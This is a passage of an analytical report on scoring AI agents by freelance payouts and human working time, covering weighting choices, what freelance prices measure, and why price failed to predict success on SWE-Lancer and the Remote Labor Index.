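| Human hours | 20% | 65% | 2.2 |
| Payout | 10% | 80% | 1.5 |

If every task has equal weight, the score is the chance that the AI completes a task picked at random from the benchmark. This still depends on what counts as one task. In their paper on the validity of time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian describe choosing weights as choosing which set of prediction problems to average over. They compare three options for METR's suite, which has 79 families of similar tasks. A family of nine tasks counts nine times if every task has equal weight, and once if every family does. METR's compromise divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so the family counts three times.

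**Human hours** give the share of the benchmark's human working time that the AI could have covered. This is the natural choice for someone who wants to know how much labour an AI could save, and it ignores differences in hourly pay. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, scored the same results with equal weights, by hours and by price. Their benchmark has 100 office tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and presentations, with partial credit for incomplete work. They published the weighted scores as totals. Dividing those by the 232.4 hours and $685.60 that the tasks add up to puts all three on one scale:

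| | Equal weights | By human hours | By price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human submission | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

GLM-5.2 ranks first with equal weights, fourth when weighted by hours and third when weighted by price. MiniMax M3 ranks last with equal weights and by price, but third by hours. Every score, including the human one, falls under both weightings because everyone did worse on longer and higher-priced tasks, so the covariance is negative throughout. The changes in rank are weaker evidence, because several models score within a point of each other and there are only 100 tasks. The prices are also less reliable than SWE-Lancer's payouts, since only about a fifth come from practitioners'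 experience of outsourcing similar work and experts estimated the rest.

**Weighting by the logarithm of payout** keeps large jobs from dominating, but the score is hard to interpret because it isn't a share of money, time or tasks. It also depends on the currency unit. Pricing the same jobs in cents instead of dollars raises the small-job agent's score from 72% to 75%. Weighting by the square root also reduces the influence of large payouts and gives the same score in any currency unit, but that score isn't a share of anything useful either. Logarithms work better on the horizontal axis of a curve like METR's, which shows how success changes with job size, because there they don't affect how much each job counts.

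An estimate of how much of a whole market's spending goes to work that an AI can do should use market shares as weights, because a benchmark's own mix of tasks may reflect little more than how its builders collected them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, uses a set with five tasks for each occupation. Equal weights would treat every occupation as equally important to the economy, so the method weights the results by the economic size of each sector. It does not weight by total wages, because wages already enter the value assigned to each task and would be counted twice.

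The same mistake is possible with freelance jobs, where multiplying each job's payout by its type's share of market spending would count price twice. The correct procedure is to calculate an earn rate within each type of job and then average those rates, using the market shares as weights. For SWE-Lancer, this would reduce the influence of the kinds of work Expensify happened to need most. But if a benchmark has no jobs of some type, such as setting up servers, there is no result to weight.

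## What a freelance price measures

A freelance job's payout is the sum that one client and one freelancer agreed on. It depends partly on how much work the job takes, and partly on who the client and freelancer are and how they reached a deal. People often treat the payout as the job's economic value, but an AI that completes a $1,000 job doesn't necessarily produce $1,000 of value.

### Hours times rate

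The simplest model of a price is

$$\text{price} = \text{expected hours} \times \text{hourly rate}$$

A forum post titled *Looking for a PureScript developer for a short term job* shows both parts. The client wanted a change to a library written in PureScript, a little-used programming language, and thought an experienced person would need about five hours or less. The client offered $500 as a starting point, or at least $100 an hour.

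The formula uses expected hours because clients and freelancers usually agree on a price in advance. On the marketplace Freelancer.com, clients posted fixed-price jobs 2.7 times as often as hourly ones between 2021 and 2024, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). A theoretical paper, *Revenue Management on an On-Demand Service Platform* (2018), shows that the best price per job for a worker serving a stream of customers is the best hourly price times the mean duration of a job. Two bugs with similar descriptions would therefore get the same price, even if one took two hours to fix and the other thirty. An AI is probably more likely to fail on the thirty-hour bug, but the payouts don't reflect that difference.

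The time needed for a large project is especially hard to predict, and a freelancer working for a fixed price gets no extra pay if it takes longer than expected. Freelancers may ask for more money to cover this risk, so part of a large payout may be compensation for the risk rather than pay for work.

Expensify sets a job's price before it chooses a freelancer's diagnosis of the problem. In May 2024, its public issue list showed a $250 label on a bug about who could post in a chat room by default, while the company was still inviting proposals. The $250 was probably a standard starting price rather than an estimate for that bug, since it is also the lowest payout Expensify reports. When many jobs share a starting price, their payouts can't indicate which are harder.

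There is some direct evidence that freelance pay rises with hours worked. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, examined the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from Upwork projects in design, video and other mostly visual work. The hours freelancers reported correlated well with what clients had paid them. But the freelancers were reporting on old projects, and some may have worked out the hours from the pay, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is. There are also clear exceptions. The most expensive of the ten public projects, a set of interior design renderings for an apartment, took 22 hours, while a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds took 60 hours and cost less.

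How closely price tracks hours in a given benchmark depends on whether hours or rates vary more. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If hours *H* and rates *R* vary independently, hours account for this share of the variation in log price:

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(\log H)}{\operatorname{var}(\log H) + \operatorname{var}(\log R)}$$

If hourly rates typically differ from the average by a factor of two and hours by a factor of four, hours account for 80% of the variation in price. If the jobs are similar in size, with hours typically differing by a factor of only 1.4, that share falls to about 20%. Price is therefore probably a reasonable guide to size across SWE-Lancer's whole range, from $50 to $32,000, but a poor guide to which of two $500 jobs involves more work.

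### What moves the rate

Rates differ most between occupations. The Remote Labor Index projects took an average of 29 hours and cost clients an average of $600, or about $21 an hour. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than $600, which is over $300 an hour, or about 15 times as much. A two-hour legal task could therefore count for more in a dollar score than a 29-hour animation project.

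The premium for a scarce skill is usually smaller. Stephany and Teutloff (2022), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, estimated the value of 962 skills from the pay of US freelancers and found that AI skills raised wages by 21% on average. A skill was worth more when people could combine it with many other valuable skills, and its value varied from person to person. Illustration, for instance, adds more to a logo designer's income than Korean translation would.

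The freelancer's country matters more. On one large job platform, Indian freelancers earn on average a third of what American freelancers do, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU. The underlying study, *The International Price of Remote Work*, found that a worker's country accounts for almost a third of the variance in remote wages, and that differences in occupation, observable worker characteristics and employers' locations don't explain the pattern. Cavallo, Drenik and Cravino (2019), in *Using online data for international wage comparisons*, found large wage gaps between countries even within narrowly defined occupations. They attribute about 70% of the variation in average wages between countries to real exchange rates, which compare how expensive countries are. Economic Innovation Group's *U.S. Remote Workers in a Global Economy* (2023) reports that American workers earn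 a premium on Upwork and that the pattern is similar among global businesses, so clients' preference for workers from their own country doesn't fully explain it.

None of this makes a bug harder for an AI. If an American charges $750 for a fix and an Indian freelancer charges $250 for the same fix, a benchmark weighted by pay would give the American's fix three times the weight. Expensify posts one price for everyone, which should make this less of a problem in SWE-Lancer than in a benchmark drawn from all of Upwork. Rates on Upwork can be very low. Upwork's *Our minimum hourly and fixed price rates* allows a client to pay $30 for ten hours of reviewing a website.

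Urgency can raise a price without adding any work. According to Upwork's *Pay a Bonus*, clients can pay bonuses for finishing early or for tasks outside the original scope. A benchmark that records only the agreed price leaves these out. The risk of not being paid can also raise prices. A freelancer who expects to be paid nine times out of ten needs about $556 for a job they would otherwise do for $500. Expensify warns contributors that they may not be paid if they haven't verified their Upwork profiles.

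Competition among freelancers usually lowers prices. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, reported around 2019 that many Upwork projects drew 50 to 100 proposals. The lowest offer often comes from someone who has underestimated the job, which may cause problems for the client later. Jørgensen, who analysed nearly 4.8 million bids for 785,326 small software projects, found that choosing a bid 25% below the average was associated with a 9% increase in the frequency of failure.

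Expensify's freelancers compete by doing unpaid work instead. Suppose five people each spend two hours tracing a $250 bug and writing a proposal, and the winner spends three more hours on the fix. The winner earns $50 an hour, but the five together earn about $19 an hour for 13 hours of work. In an individual-contributor task the model has to do both the tracing and the fixing, so five hours is the better measure of the task. Over time, though, the price has to be high enough to make up for losing proposals, or freelancers will stop writing proposals.

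If nobody takes a job, the client can raise the price. The PureScript client promised to pay more to anyone with a strong argument for it. A higher price can reflect difficulty the client hadn't noticed, because people who understood the job have turned it down. They may also have turned it down because it was dull or badly described. The size of the increase also depends on how long the client is willing to wait.

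Some clients also pay more for work that matters more to them. Open Collective, a fundraising platform with open-source code, used to pay outside programmers by complexity alone, offering $100 for minimal or unknown complexity, $200 for simple jobs and $500 for medium ones. Since July 2020 it has set bounties between $100 and $1,000 based on both complexity and importance, so an easy but important fix can now pay as much as a hard one that matters less.

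Prices vary widely even for the same job. For *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, published in 2009, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus sent one specification for a small web system to 81 consultancies and received 35 fixed-price bids. The standard deviation of the bids was about two thirds of their mean, roughly three times the relative spread of tenders for Norwegian road projects of similar cost. Companies can have business reasons to bid low, such as entering a new market. In *The Effects of the Format of Software Project Bidding Processes*, Jørgensen asked 30 outsourcing companies to bid on both a full and a reduced specification of a project, and found that their bids for the same work also depended on which specification they saw first.

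### Price, worth and cost

"Economic value" can refer to four different amounts:

- what the client paid
- what the finished work was worth to the client
- what the job cost the worker, mainly in time that could have gone to something else
- what the job would cost once an AI can do it

If both sides know what they are agreeing to, the first three come in a fixed order:

$$\text{cost to the worker} \;\le\; \text{price} \;\le\; \text{worth to the client}$$

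The price of a freelance job can fall anywhere between what the job costs the freelancer and what it is worth to the client. The freelancer wouldn't accept less, and the client wouldn't pay more.

The price can also fall outside these limits, because both sides are guessing when they agree on it. Anda and colleagues hired four of the bidders to build the system separately. Halfway through, the project manager at one company was tempted to cancel to avoid losing more money. The company finished the job properly to protect its reputation, so the client got a better product than the price would suggest. The client's staff also spent between 85 and 155 hours on each project clarifying requirements, testing and installing, so the work had to be worth the price plus that time.

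A worker's cost of supplying a project can also be far below its original price. The Remote Labor Index paid freelancers an average of $41 for samples of old work that clients had originally bought for an average of $600. The projects were still as hard to do, but the price of a copy depended on the short time it takes to hand over existing files.

The cost with AI has no fixed place in this order. It might be a few cents or more than the work is worth, or AI may not be able to do the job at all. Once an AI can do a job cheaply, the job's market price is likely to fall, so a payout from before then reflects what human labour cost at the time.

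The distinctions matter most for jobs where the amounts are far apart. The figures in this table are invented:

| Job | Paid | Worth to client | Cost to worker | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix that stops a costly outage | $50 | $20,000 | $30 | $1 |
| Copying thousands of old pages into a new website | $2,000 | $2,500 | $1,800 | $20 |
| Tracing a rare crash | $500 | $600 | $450 | no AI can do it |

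An AI that can only copy pages earns 78% of the payouts but provides 11% of the value, while one that can only make the one-line fix earns 2% of the payouts and provides 87% of the value. Fixing the rare crash is the only job AI can't yet do, and it accounts for 20% of the payouts and less than 3% of the value.

Whether a job's worth to the client is a better weight than its price depends on what would happen without the AI. If dozens of freelancers would have fixed the outage for about $50, the client would have avoided the $20,000 loss anyway, and an AI that fixes it for $1 saves the client about $49. For jobs that people would otherwise have done, the saving is the price minus the cost of using the AI, so the payout approximates it well when the AI is cheap. The full $20,000 counts as a saving only if nobody else was available in time. A pay-weighted score is therefore a reasonable estimate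 of how much spending on human labour an AI could replace, but not of how much clients would lose if the work went undone.

Neither amount measures difficulty. The copying job pays well because it takes a person a long time, but a simple program might do most of it. Real freelance jobs also include a good deal of work that is slow for a person but not especially hard. Brand and Burnham suspect that projects in the Remote Labor Index take so long mostly because multimedia work involves many fiddly details. These details may still be hard for an AI, but the time they take a person is a poor guide to whether an AI can handle them.

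### The case for using prices anyway

The best argument for prices is that somebody paid them. The client gave up money and the freelancer gave up time. Whoever misjudged the job bore the loss, as the company that nearly cancelled did. However, an expert who estimates ten hours for a task that takes thirty usually loses nothing.

Measuring tasks by human time often means using estimated times, as METR does for most of its longest tasks. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) describes laboratory studies in which irrelevant information strongly affected people's estimates. It can affect bids too, as the experiment with the two specifications showed. But a bid becomes a payout only if a client accepts it and the freelancer delivers, which removes at least some of the worst guesses.

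Measured times are noisy as well. Anda and colleagues used older data on 80 versions of one small program to calculate how much the programmers' hours varied. The standard deviation was about 115% of the mean overall and about 91% among those who used Java, versus about 67% for the 35 bids. The comparison is loose, since the program and conditions were different, but it suggests that a single person's time is no more dependable than a single price. METR reduces this noise by averaging several people's times where it can, but a freelance job usually has only one payout.

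This argument applies only to money paid for the same task that the AI attempts. An advertised budget is weaker evidence because the client may never have hired anyone at that price. A real payout is also weaker evidence if the AI attempts a simplified version of the paid task. SWE-Lancer's alleged imitation bugs would be an example.

### A benchmark with prices but no jobs

In *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, Noever and McKee (2025) built a benchmark that has both problems in an extreme form. They started with about 9,200 job adverts from the data analysis category on Freelancer.com, kept the fixed-price jobs with clear price information, and turned them into 1,115 short tasks that a program could grade. Each task had about four tests. The models got one attempt at each task and no tools.

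The prices came from the adverts too. Noever and McKee took the midpoint of each client's minimum and maximum budget and converted it to dollars. Because they considered these midpoints noisy, they trained a statistical model to predict them from each job's top five skill tags, such as "machine learning" or "data entry". The model accounted for about 65% of the variation in price among jobs it hadn't seen (an *R²* of about 0.65). They used the predicted price, capped at the client's maximum budget, as the task's payout.

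This method predicts the same price for two jobs with the same tags, even if one takes an afternoon and the other takes three months. Tags can capture some of the difference in hourly rates between kinds of work, but they contain little information about how long a job takes. Also, no freelancer had to agree to the price.

The task that the AI attempts may have almost nothing to do with the advertised job. The paper's example is an advert for an expert in Celonis, a program for analysing business processes, to fill a permanent post at a large consultancy. The budget was €20,000 to €50,000, with a midpoint of $38,290. The task made from this advert was a one-hour test of multiple-choice questions and text puzzles. One puzzle gives a line of text with three purchase orders and asks for the number of orders, different dates and approvals (the answer is "3,2,1"). The job's record also contains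 two lists of tags with no overlap. One has Python, SQL, Tableau, Power BI and SAP, which match the advert, and the other has SPSS, Excel and general statistics, which do not. If the price was based on the second list, it was based on the wrong skills.

The models in the study were small or inexpensive, and they did very well. The average price of failed tasks in the table comes from subtracting each model's earnings from the stated total of about $1.6 million.

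| Model | Pass rate | Earned | Share of $1.6 million | Average price, passed | Average price, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.7% | $1,521,617 | 95% | $1,735 | about $330 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.3% | $1,491,372 | 93% | $1,730 | about $430 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.5% | $1,327,080 | 83% | $1,737 | about $780 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | $702,372 | 44% | $1,482 | about $1,400 |

Haiku did far better here than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from the same family, did on SWE-Lancer, because these tasks were much easier. Noever and McKee compare their difficulty to easy or medium problems on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. They acknowledge that their results are probably too optimistic about AI freelancers, because real clients are vague and change their minds. Haiku only solved puzzles that had been given prices from job adverts, so the $1.52 million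 figure is a misleading measure of how much freelance work it could do.

The last two columns show that those prices had little to do with difficulty. The paper's own totals show that the tasks Mistral failed were slightly cheaper on average than the ones it passed, although the paper suggests that Mistral tended to fail the more complex, higher-budget tasks. The tasks Haiku passed were priced more than five times as high on average as the ones it failed.

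The paper's totals don't match its average price. At the stated average of $306, the 1,115 tasks would be worth about $341,000, not $1.6 million, and Haiku "earned" more than four times that amount. A total of $1.6 million would require an average of about $1,435. Some tasks may have kept their original budgets, since about 33 tasks priced like the Celonis post would make up the difference. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy, and elsewhere it puts Mistral's potential earnings below half a million dollars, although its results list $702,372. Without a corrected price list, the earnings can't be used even to compare the four models. The pass rates don't depend on the prices, so they still measure how many short, clearly specified puzzles each model can solve.

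## Whether dearer and longer jobs are harder for AI

A time horizon is meaningful only if an AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and a task-value horizon only if it succeeds less often as pay rises. On METR's software tasks, success falls with length. On SWE-Lancer, METR found no significant link between price and success, and on a wide range of other freelance work, even length makes little difference. Some possible explanations point to a problem with measuring tasks in dollars, and others to a problem with horizons in general.

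### Why the slope matters

With payouts in place of human times in METR's curve, the slope *β* is the fall in the log-odds of success each time the payout doubles. Take one AI that completes 26% of $500 jobs and a better one that completes 60% of them. Their horizons depend heavily on the slope:

| Slope per doubling of payout | Horizon of the 26% AI | Horizon of the 60% AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about $150 | about $800 |
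| 0.25 | about $28 | about $1,540 |
| 0.05 | about $0.00025 | about $138,000 |

The better AI's horizon is about five times the other's with a slope of 0.6, and more than 500 million times the other's with a slope of 0.05. At the lower slope, both horizons lie far outside SWE-Lancer's price range.

METR uses a cutoff to avoid such results. If more than half of the AIs tested on a benchmark have a slope below 0.25, it considers the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to mean anything. At a slope of 0.25, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28. On METR's own software suite, the slope averages about 0.6, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The exact cutoff is a matter of judgement, but horizons near it are already hard to use. At a slope of 0.25, an AI's 50% horizon is 47 times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with five times as long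 at 0.6.

Measuring a slope requires results for individual tasks, or at least for groups of easier and harder ones. When only an overall score is available for a benchmark, METR assumes a slope of 0.6 to calculate the horizon. That horizon can't show whether longer tasks are harder, because the calculation already assumes they are.

Nearly flat curves can also make progress look faster than it is. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from US occupations. The length of task that leading models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but their success rate on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, because a flat curve produces short doubling times.

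### The result on SWE-Lancer

In July 2025 METR looked for horizons in benchmarks from several other fields and discussed SWE-Lancer as a case where the method fails. The success of OpenAI's o1 on a task was not significantly correlated with the task's price range. This surprised METR, because SWE-Lancer seemed to test much the same skills as other realistic software benchmarks, including part of METR's own suite. METR concluded that a task-value horizon for SWE-Lancer would probably not be meaningful, so it recommended using the earn rate or the pass rate instead. The reason for the lack of correlation was still unknown in January 2026, according to a METR note by Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper.

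The slope could differ from zero even though the correlation wasn't significant. o1 passed only 16.5% of the individual-contributor tasks in SWE-Lancer Diamond, which would be about 33 of the 198 in the current version. If payouts typically differ from the average by a factor of three, the 95% interval around a slope estimated from these results would extend about 0.24 in each direction. A slope of 0.6 would be clear in such data, but METR could easily have missed a slope near its cutoff.

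OpenAI's totals allow a rough check. In a hypothetical set with equal numbers of jobs at $250, $500, $1,000 and $2,000, an agent with a slope of 0.6 and an overall pass rate of 26% would complete 44% of the cheapest jobs and 11% of the most expensive, and would earn 18% of the money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of Diamond's individual-contributor tasks and earned 24.5% of the money for them. GPT-4.5 passed 20% and earned about 18%. In the hypothetical set, such small gaps between pass rate and share of money earned would correspond to slopes of 0.1 to 0.2. This agrees with METR's result for o1, but it is weak evidence. A single $16,000 job would make up nearly 7% of the money available for these tasks, so one lucky success could hide a much steeper slope.

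METR found a similar problem with the length of videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would drop below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On a second benchmark, METR compared GPT-4o-mini's success rate with the length of footage needed to answer each question. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more reasoning steps than questions about short ones. Likewise, a job's price may go up for reasons that don't make it harder.

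### Longer projects outside software

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tested directly whether projects that take people longer are harder for AI. It used the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of mostly visual freelance projects, and compared recent models' success rates on projects grouped by how long they had taken the professionals. Success rates were flat or slightly higher on longer projects. The Center concluded that time-horizon analysis doesn't work on such varied projects, although it accepts the method for coding. For instance, a skilled professional can transcribe music quickly but current models can't do it, while a piece of digital art that takes a person hours may take a model minutes.

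This result is less uncertain than the one for o1, even though the models succeeded on few projects, because project lengths vary a great deal. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the professional on 15.8% of the 240 projects, or about 38. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a median length of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, which implies that projects typically differ from the median by a factor of about four. With a slope of 0.6, a model that completes 16% of projects of median length would complete 39% of those a quarter as long and 5% of those four times as long. A difference that large would be hard to miss, even with only 38 successes.

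The survey by Mertens and colleagues also found a shallow slope. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, or about 0.08 per doubling, which is well below METR's cutoff. In half of the 22 job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

For computer and mathematical occupations the slope was about 0.09 per doubling, which seems to contradict the Center's view that task length is a useful measure for coding. But these tasks differ greatly from METR's. The models had no files to edit or program to run, they could write no more than 700 words, and a worker judged each answer by reading it. If a task takes a person a week, an answer that short is probably only part of what the person would produce. The survey is therefore better evidence about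 written advice on computer work than about agents building software.

Human time does predict some of the difficulty in another kind of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, and counts a task as hard if five models average below 0.3 out of 1. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% are hard, compared with 57% of those that take up to two hours and 76% of longer tasks. Many of the short tasks are hard for agents because they require reading the screen and interacting with it precisely, which is easy for people.

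### Noisy prices and similar jobs

One possible explanation for the SWE-Lancer result is that payouts are a noisy measure of how much work a job takes. Suppose an AI's success depends only on human hours, with METR's average slope of 0.6, and hourly rates vary independently of hours. The slope for price is then 0.6 times the share of the variation in log price that comes from hours. For rates that typically differ from the average by a factor of two, this gives:

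| Typical difference in hours | Share of price variation due to hours | Slope for price |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 | 80% | 0.48 |
| Factor of 2 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Factor of 1.4 | 20% | 0.12 |

Noise therefore matters most when the jobs are similar in size. Anda and colleagues collected 35 bids for one software specification, and the bids typically differed by a factor of about 1.8. Noise that large would push the slope below METR's cutoff only if the jobs' hours typically differed by less than a factor of 1.7.

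SWE-Lancer may come close to this. It has a few very expensive jobs, but its individual-contributor tasks pay only about $540 on average. If the lowest payout is $250, as Expensify reports, at most one in six of these tasks could have paid $2,000 or more.

A narrow range of job sizes makes the slope harder to detect, though it doesn't flatten the slope by itself. Where the range falls also matters. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch in METR's suite for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. A benchmark made only of those tasks would probably fail METR's test, although the full suite passes it.

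If noise in prices is the explanation, success on SWE-Lancer should fall as measured hours rise, even though it doesn't clearly fall as price rises. But nobody seems to have timed people on the tasks. Upwork data suggest that prices reflect hours on average. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI analysis, found that fixed-price budgets for AI-related jobs were about 52% higher than for other jobs of the same type posted in the same month. Hourly rates barely differed, and freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked substantially more hours. However, averaging over many jobs smooths out the noise in individual prices, and these were advertised budgets rather than payouts.

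In the office benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, higher-priced tasks tended to be harder for AI, but experts estimated most of the prices and may have set them higher for tasks that looked difficult.

Noisy prices can't explain the Remote Labor Index result, because the Center for AI Safety used hours. The hours could also be wrong, since the freelancers reported their own, but the errors would have to be very large. Mertens and colleagues simulated this for their survey by adding random errors to task lengths. They started from a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in time, their figure for METR's tasks, and found that reducing it to the 0.27 they had observed would require half of the task lengths to be wrong by a factor of more than 5.5. Their starting slope equals only 0.33 per doubling, so starting from METR's average of 0.6 would require even larger errors. Random errors also can't make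 success rise with length, so if the slight rise on the Remote Labor Index is real, something else must cause it.

### Pay for tedium or urgency

If extra pay for urgent or important fixes explains the SWE-Lancer result, AI should still succeed less often on jobs that take humans longer, but its success should be unrelated to the extra pay.

Tedious work takes more hours as well as costing more. Whether longer work is harder for an AI depends partly on how much its steps rely on one another. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the whole job, it completes a ten-step job 90% of the time and a hundred-step job 37% of the time. Mertens and colleagues offer a similar model of dependent steps as one possible reason why success falls with length. They suggest that it falls more steeply in fields where longer tasks contain longer chains of such steps.

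Retouching a hundred photographs takes a person a long time, but a mistake in one photograph doesn't spoil the rest. An agent that can retouch one photograph and check the result can probably do all hundred. Jobs like this would make success look unrelated to both price and hours, as it does on the Remote Labor Index. If they are the cause, success should fall as price and hours rise among jobs in which each step depends on the previous ones.

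Tedium is a less convincing explanation for SWE-Lancer. A model must pass every test, so a larger job with more behaviour to test gives it more chances to fail. This makes the lack of a link between price and difficulty more surprising.

### Mixing different kinds of work

AI is much better at some kinds of freelance work than others. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 322 simple fixed-price jobs from Upwork. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed 68% of the web, mobile and software jobs, 51% of the writing jobs and 21% of the administrative jobs. GPT-5 completed 53%, 14% and 6%. If software jobs usually pay more than administrative ones, which seems likely, a comparison across all the jobs could show success rising with price even if higher-paying jobs were harder within each category.

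Combining SWE-Lancer's management and individual-contributor tasks into one score can hide a link between higher prices and lower success, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the management tasks, which also pay more. But mixing the two can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and GPT-4.5 show only a weak link between price and success on individual-contributor tasks alone.

Mixing can flatten a curve even when every kind of work is equally common at every length. Imagine that an AI's chance of success halves with every extra 10 minutes of human time when it transcribes music, and with every extra 10 hours when it writes code. If half of the tasks at each length are music and half are code, its success rates are:

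| Human time | Music | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13% | 97% | 55% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 93% | 47% |
| 2 hours | under 0.1% | 87% | 44% |
| 4 hours | under 0.1% | 76% | 38% |

Between one and two hours, the slope is only 0.16 for all the tasks together, but about 0.7 for code and more than 4 for music. Nearly all the music tasks are already failures by the one-hour mark, so their success rate can't fall much further.

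*Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes a related point about horizon curves. One set of results on many different tasks isn't enough to distinguish changes in the risk of failure during a task from differences between the tasks. That requires repeated runs of the same agent on the same tasks.

If mixing different kinds of work explains the flat curve, the slope should get steeper when the comparison is limited to one kind. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, it instead fell from 0.24 to 0.17 per tenfold increase in time when they compared tasks only within the same occupation. Fitting each AI separately didn't generally produce steep slopes either. Differences between occupations therefore don't account for the flat curve in that survey, although tasks within one occupation can also vary a lot.

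Mixing categories of work remains a plausible explanation for the Remote Labor Index's results, which cover 23 of Upwork's categories. A test within categories would have little data, since each has only about ten projects on average and the best model succeeded on only 38 projects in total.

### Bad prices or well-chosen tasks

If price is a poor measure of difficulty, the SWE-Lancer result does not affect METR's time horizons. But models may succeed less often on METR's longer tasks partly because of how METR chose its tasks.

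Kwa acknowledges in the METR note that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, and that this could bias the selection. If a suite's builders mainly seek long tasks that current models fail, and add short ones that nearly everyone finds easy, success will fall with length even if the link is weak in ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and unrealistic. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original data took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. It also suggests that a horizon might add little information beyond a plain accuracy score.

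Nguyen and Fithian found some support for that suggestion. They calculated an ability score for each AI from its results, then rescaled the scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The two sets were almost identical, with an *R²* of 0.996. In METR's suite, a horizon is therefore close to an ability score expressed in hours. The hours make the score easier to understand, but only if human time predicts difficulty.

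The evidence from other coding benchmarks that longer jobs are harder for AI is partly circular. METR found that success fell even more steeply with time on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on its own suite. But it had no measured human times for LiveCodeBench, so it assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for problems labelled easy, medium and hard. Because these times were based on difficulty labels, success was bound to fall as they rose. The two slopes would match only if hard LiveCodeBench problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the assumed five times.

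Still, the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain all of METR's slope. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase in time. AI performance also matched the contractors' times in METR's small experiment on its own software, where the issues came from ordinary work.

Even in METR's suite, length leaves much of the difficulty unexplained. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an AI's chance of success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so tasks of the same length must differ consistently in how hard they are for a given AI. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested factors that might make some tasks easier or harder than expected for their length, using results from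 four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but the factors looked unpromising.

Price probably fails to predict success on SWE-Lancer because the prices are noisy and closely bunched. Human time does predict success on METR's software tasks, and Expensify set at least some of its prices before anyone had diagnosed the fault. Noisy prices are not enough to explain the Remote Labor Index results, because hours also fail to predict success there. Those results suggest that a horizon, whether in dollars or hours, should cover only one kind of work and be reported with its slope.

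SWE-Lancer's public data would allow a better test. Inspect Evals provides the price and type of every task, so anyone can run newer models and estimate the slope for individual-contributor tasks alone. Nobody seems to have published this. A model that passed half of the 195 usable tasks would give an interval for the slope about a quarter narrower than o1's results would. With results from many models, researchers could also use Nguyen and Fithian's method, which estimates how hard each task is for AI and then plots that difficulty against another measure, such as price.

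They warn that if difficulty varies widely but doesn't rise with the measure used, it may be hard to predict at all, or the measure may be the wrong one. Timing people on the same tasks would help show which is true. If AI success fell as human time rose but not as price rose, the likely problem would be that pay is a poor measure of difficulty. If success fell with neither, METR's horizons would look much more dependent on the tasks METR chose.

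## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects scored in dollars

SWE-Lancer's programming tasks are all changes to one existing app. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, released a much broader test called the Remote Labor Index. In each task, the AI must turn a client's brief into a finished project, such as an advertising video, a floor plan or a browser game. Most of the projects aren't software. The index scores the AI in dollars as well as in projects completed.

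### The projects and their prices

The index has 240 projects worth $143,991 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects are very large. The most expensive cost $22,500, about 16% of the total.

To collect the projects, Mazeika and colleagues advertised on Upwork for specialists in dozens of kinds of work and hired 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past jobs. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site. The team kept 207 of the 550 samples. It found most of the index's other projects online and asked their creators how long the work took and its price.

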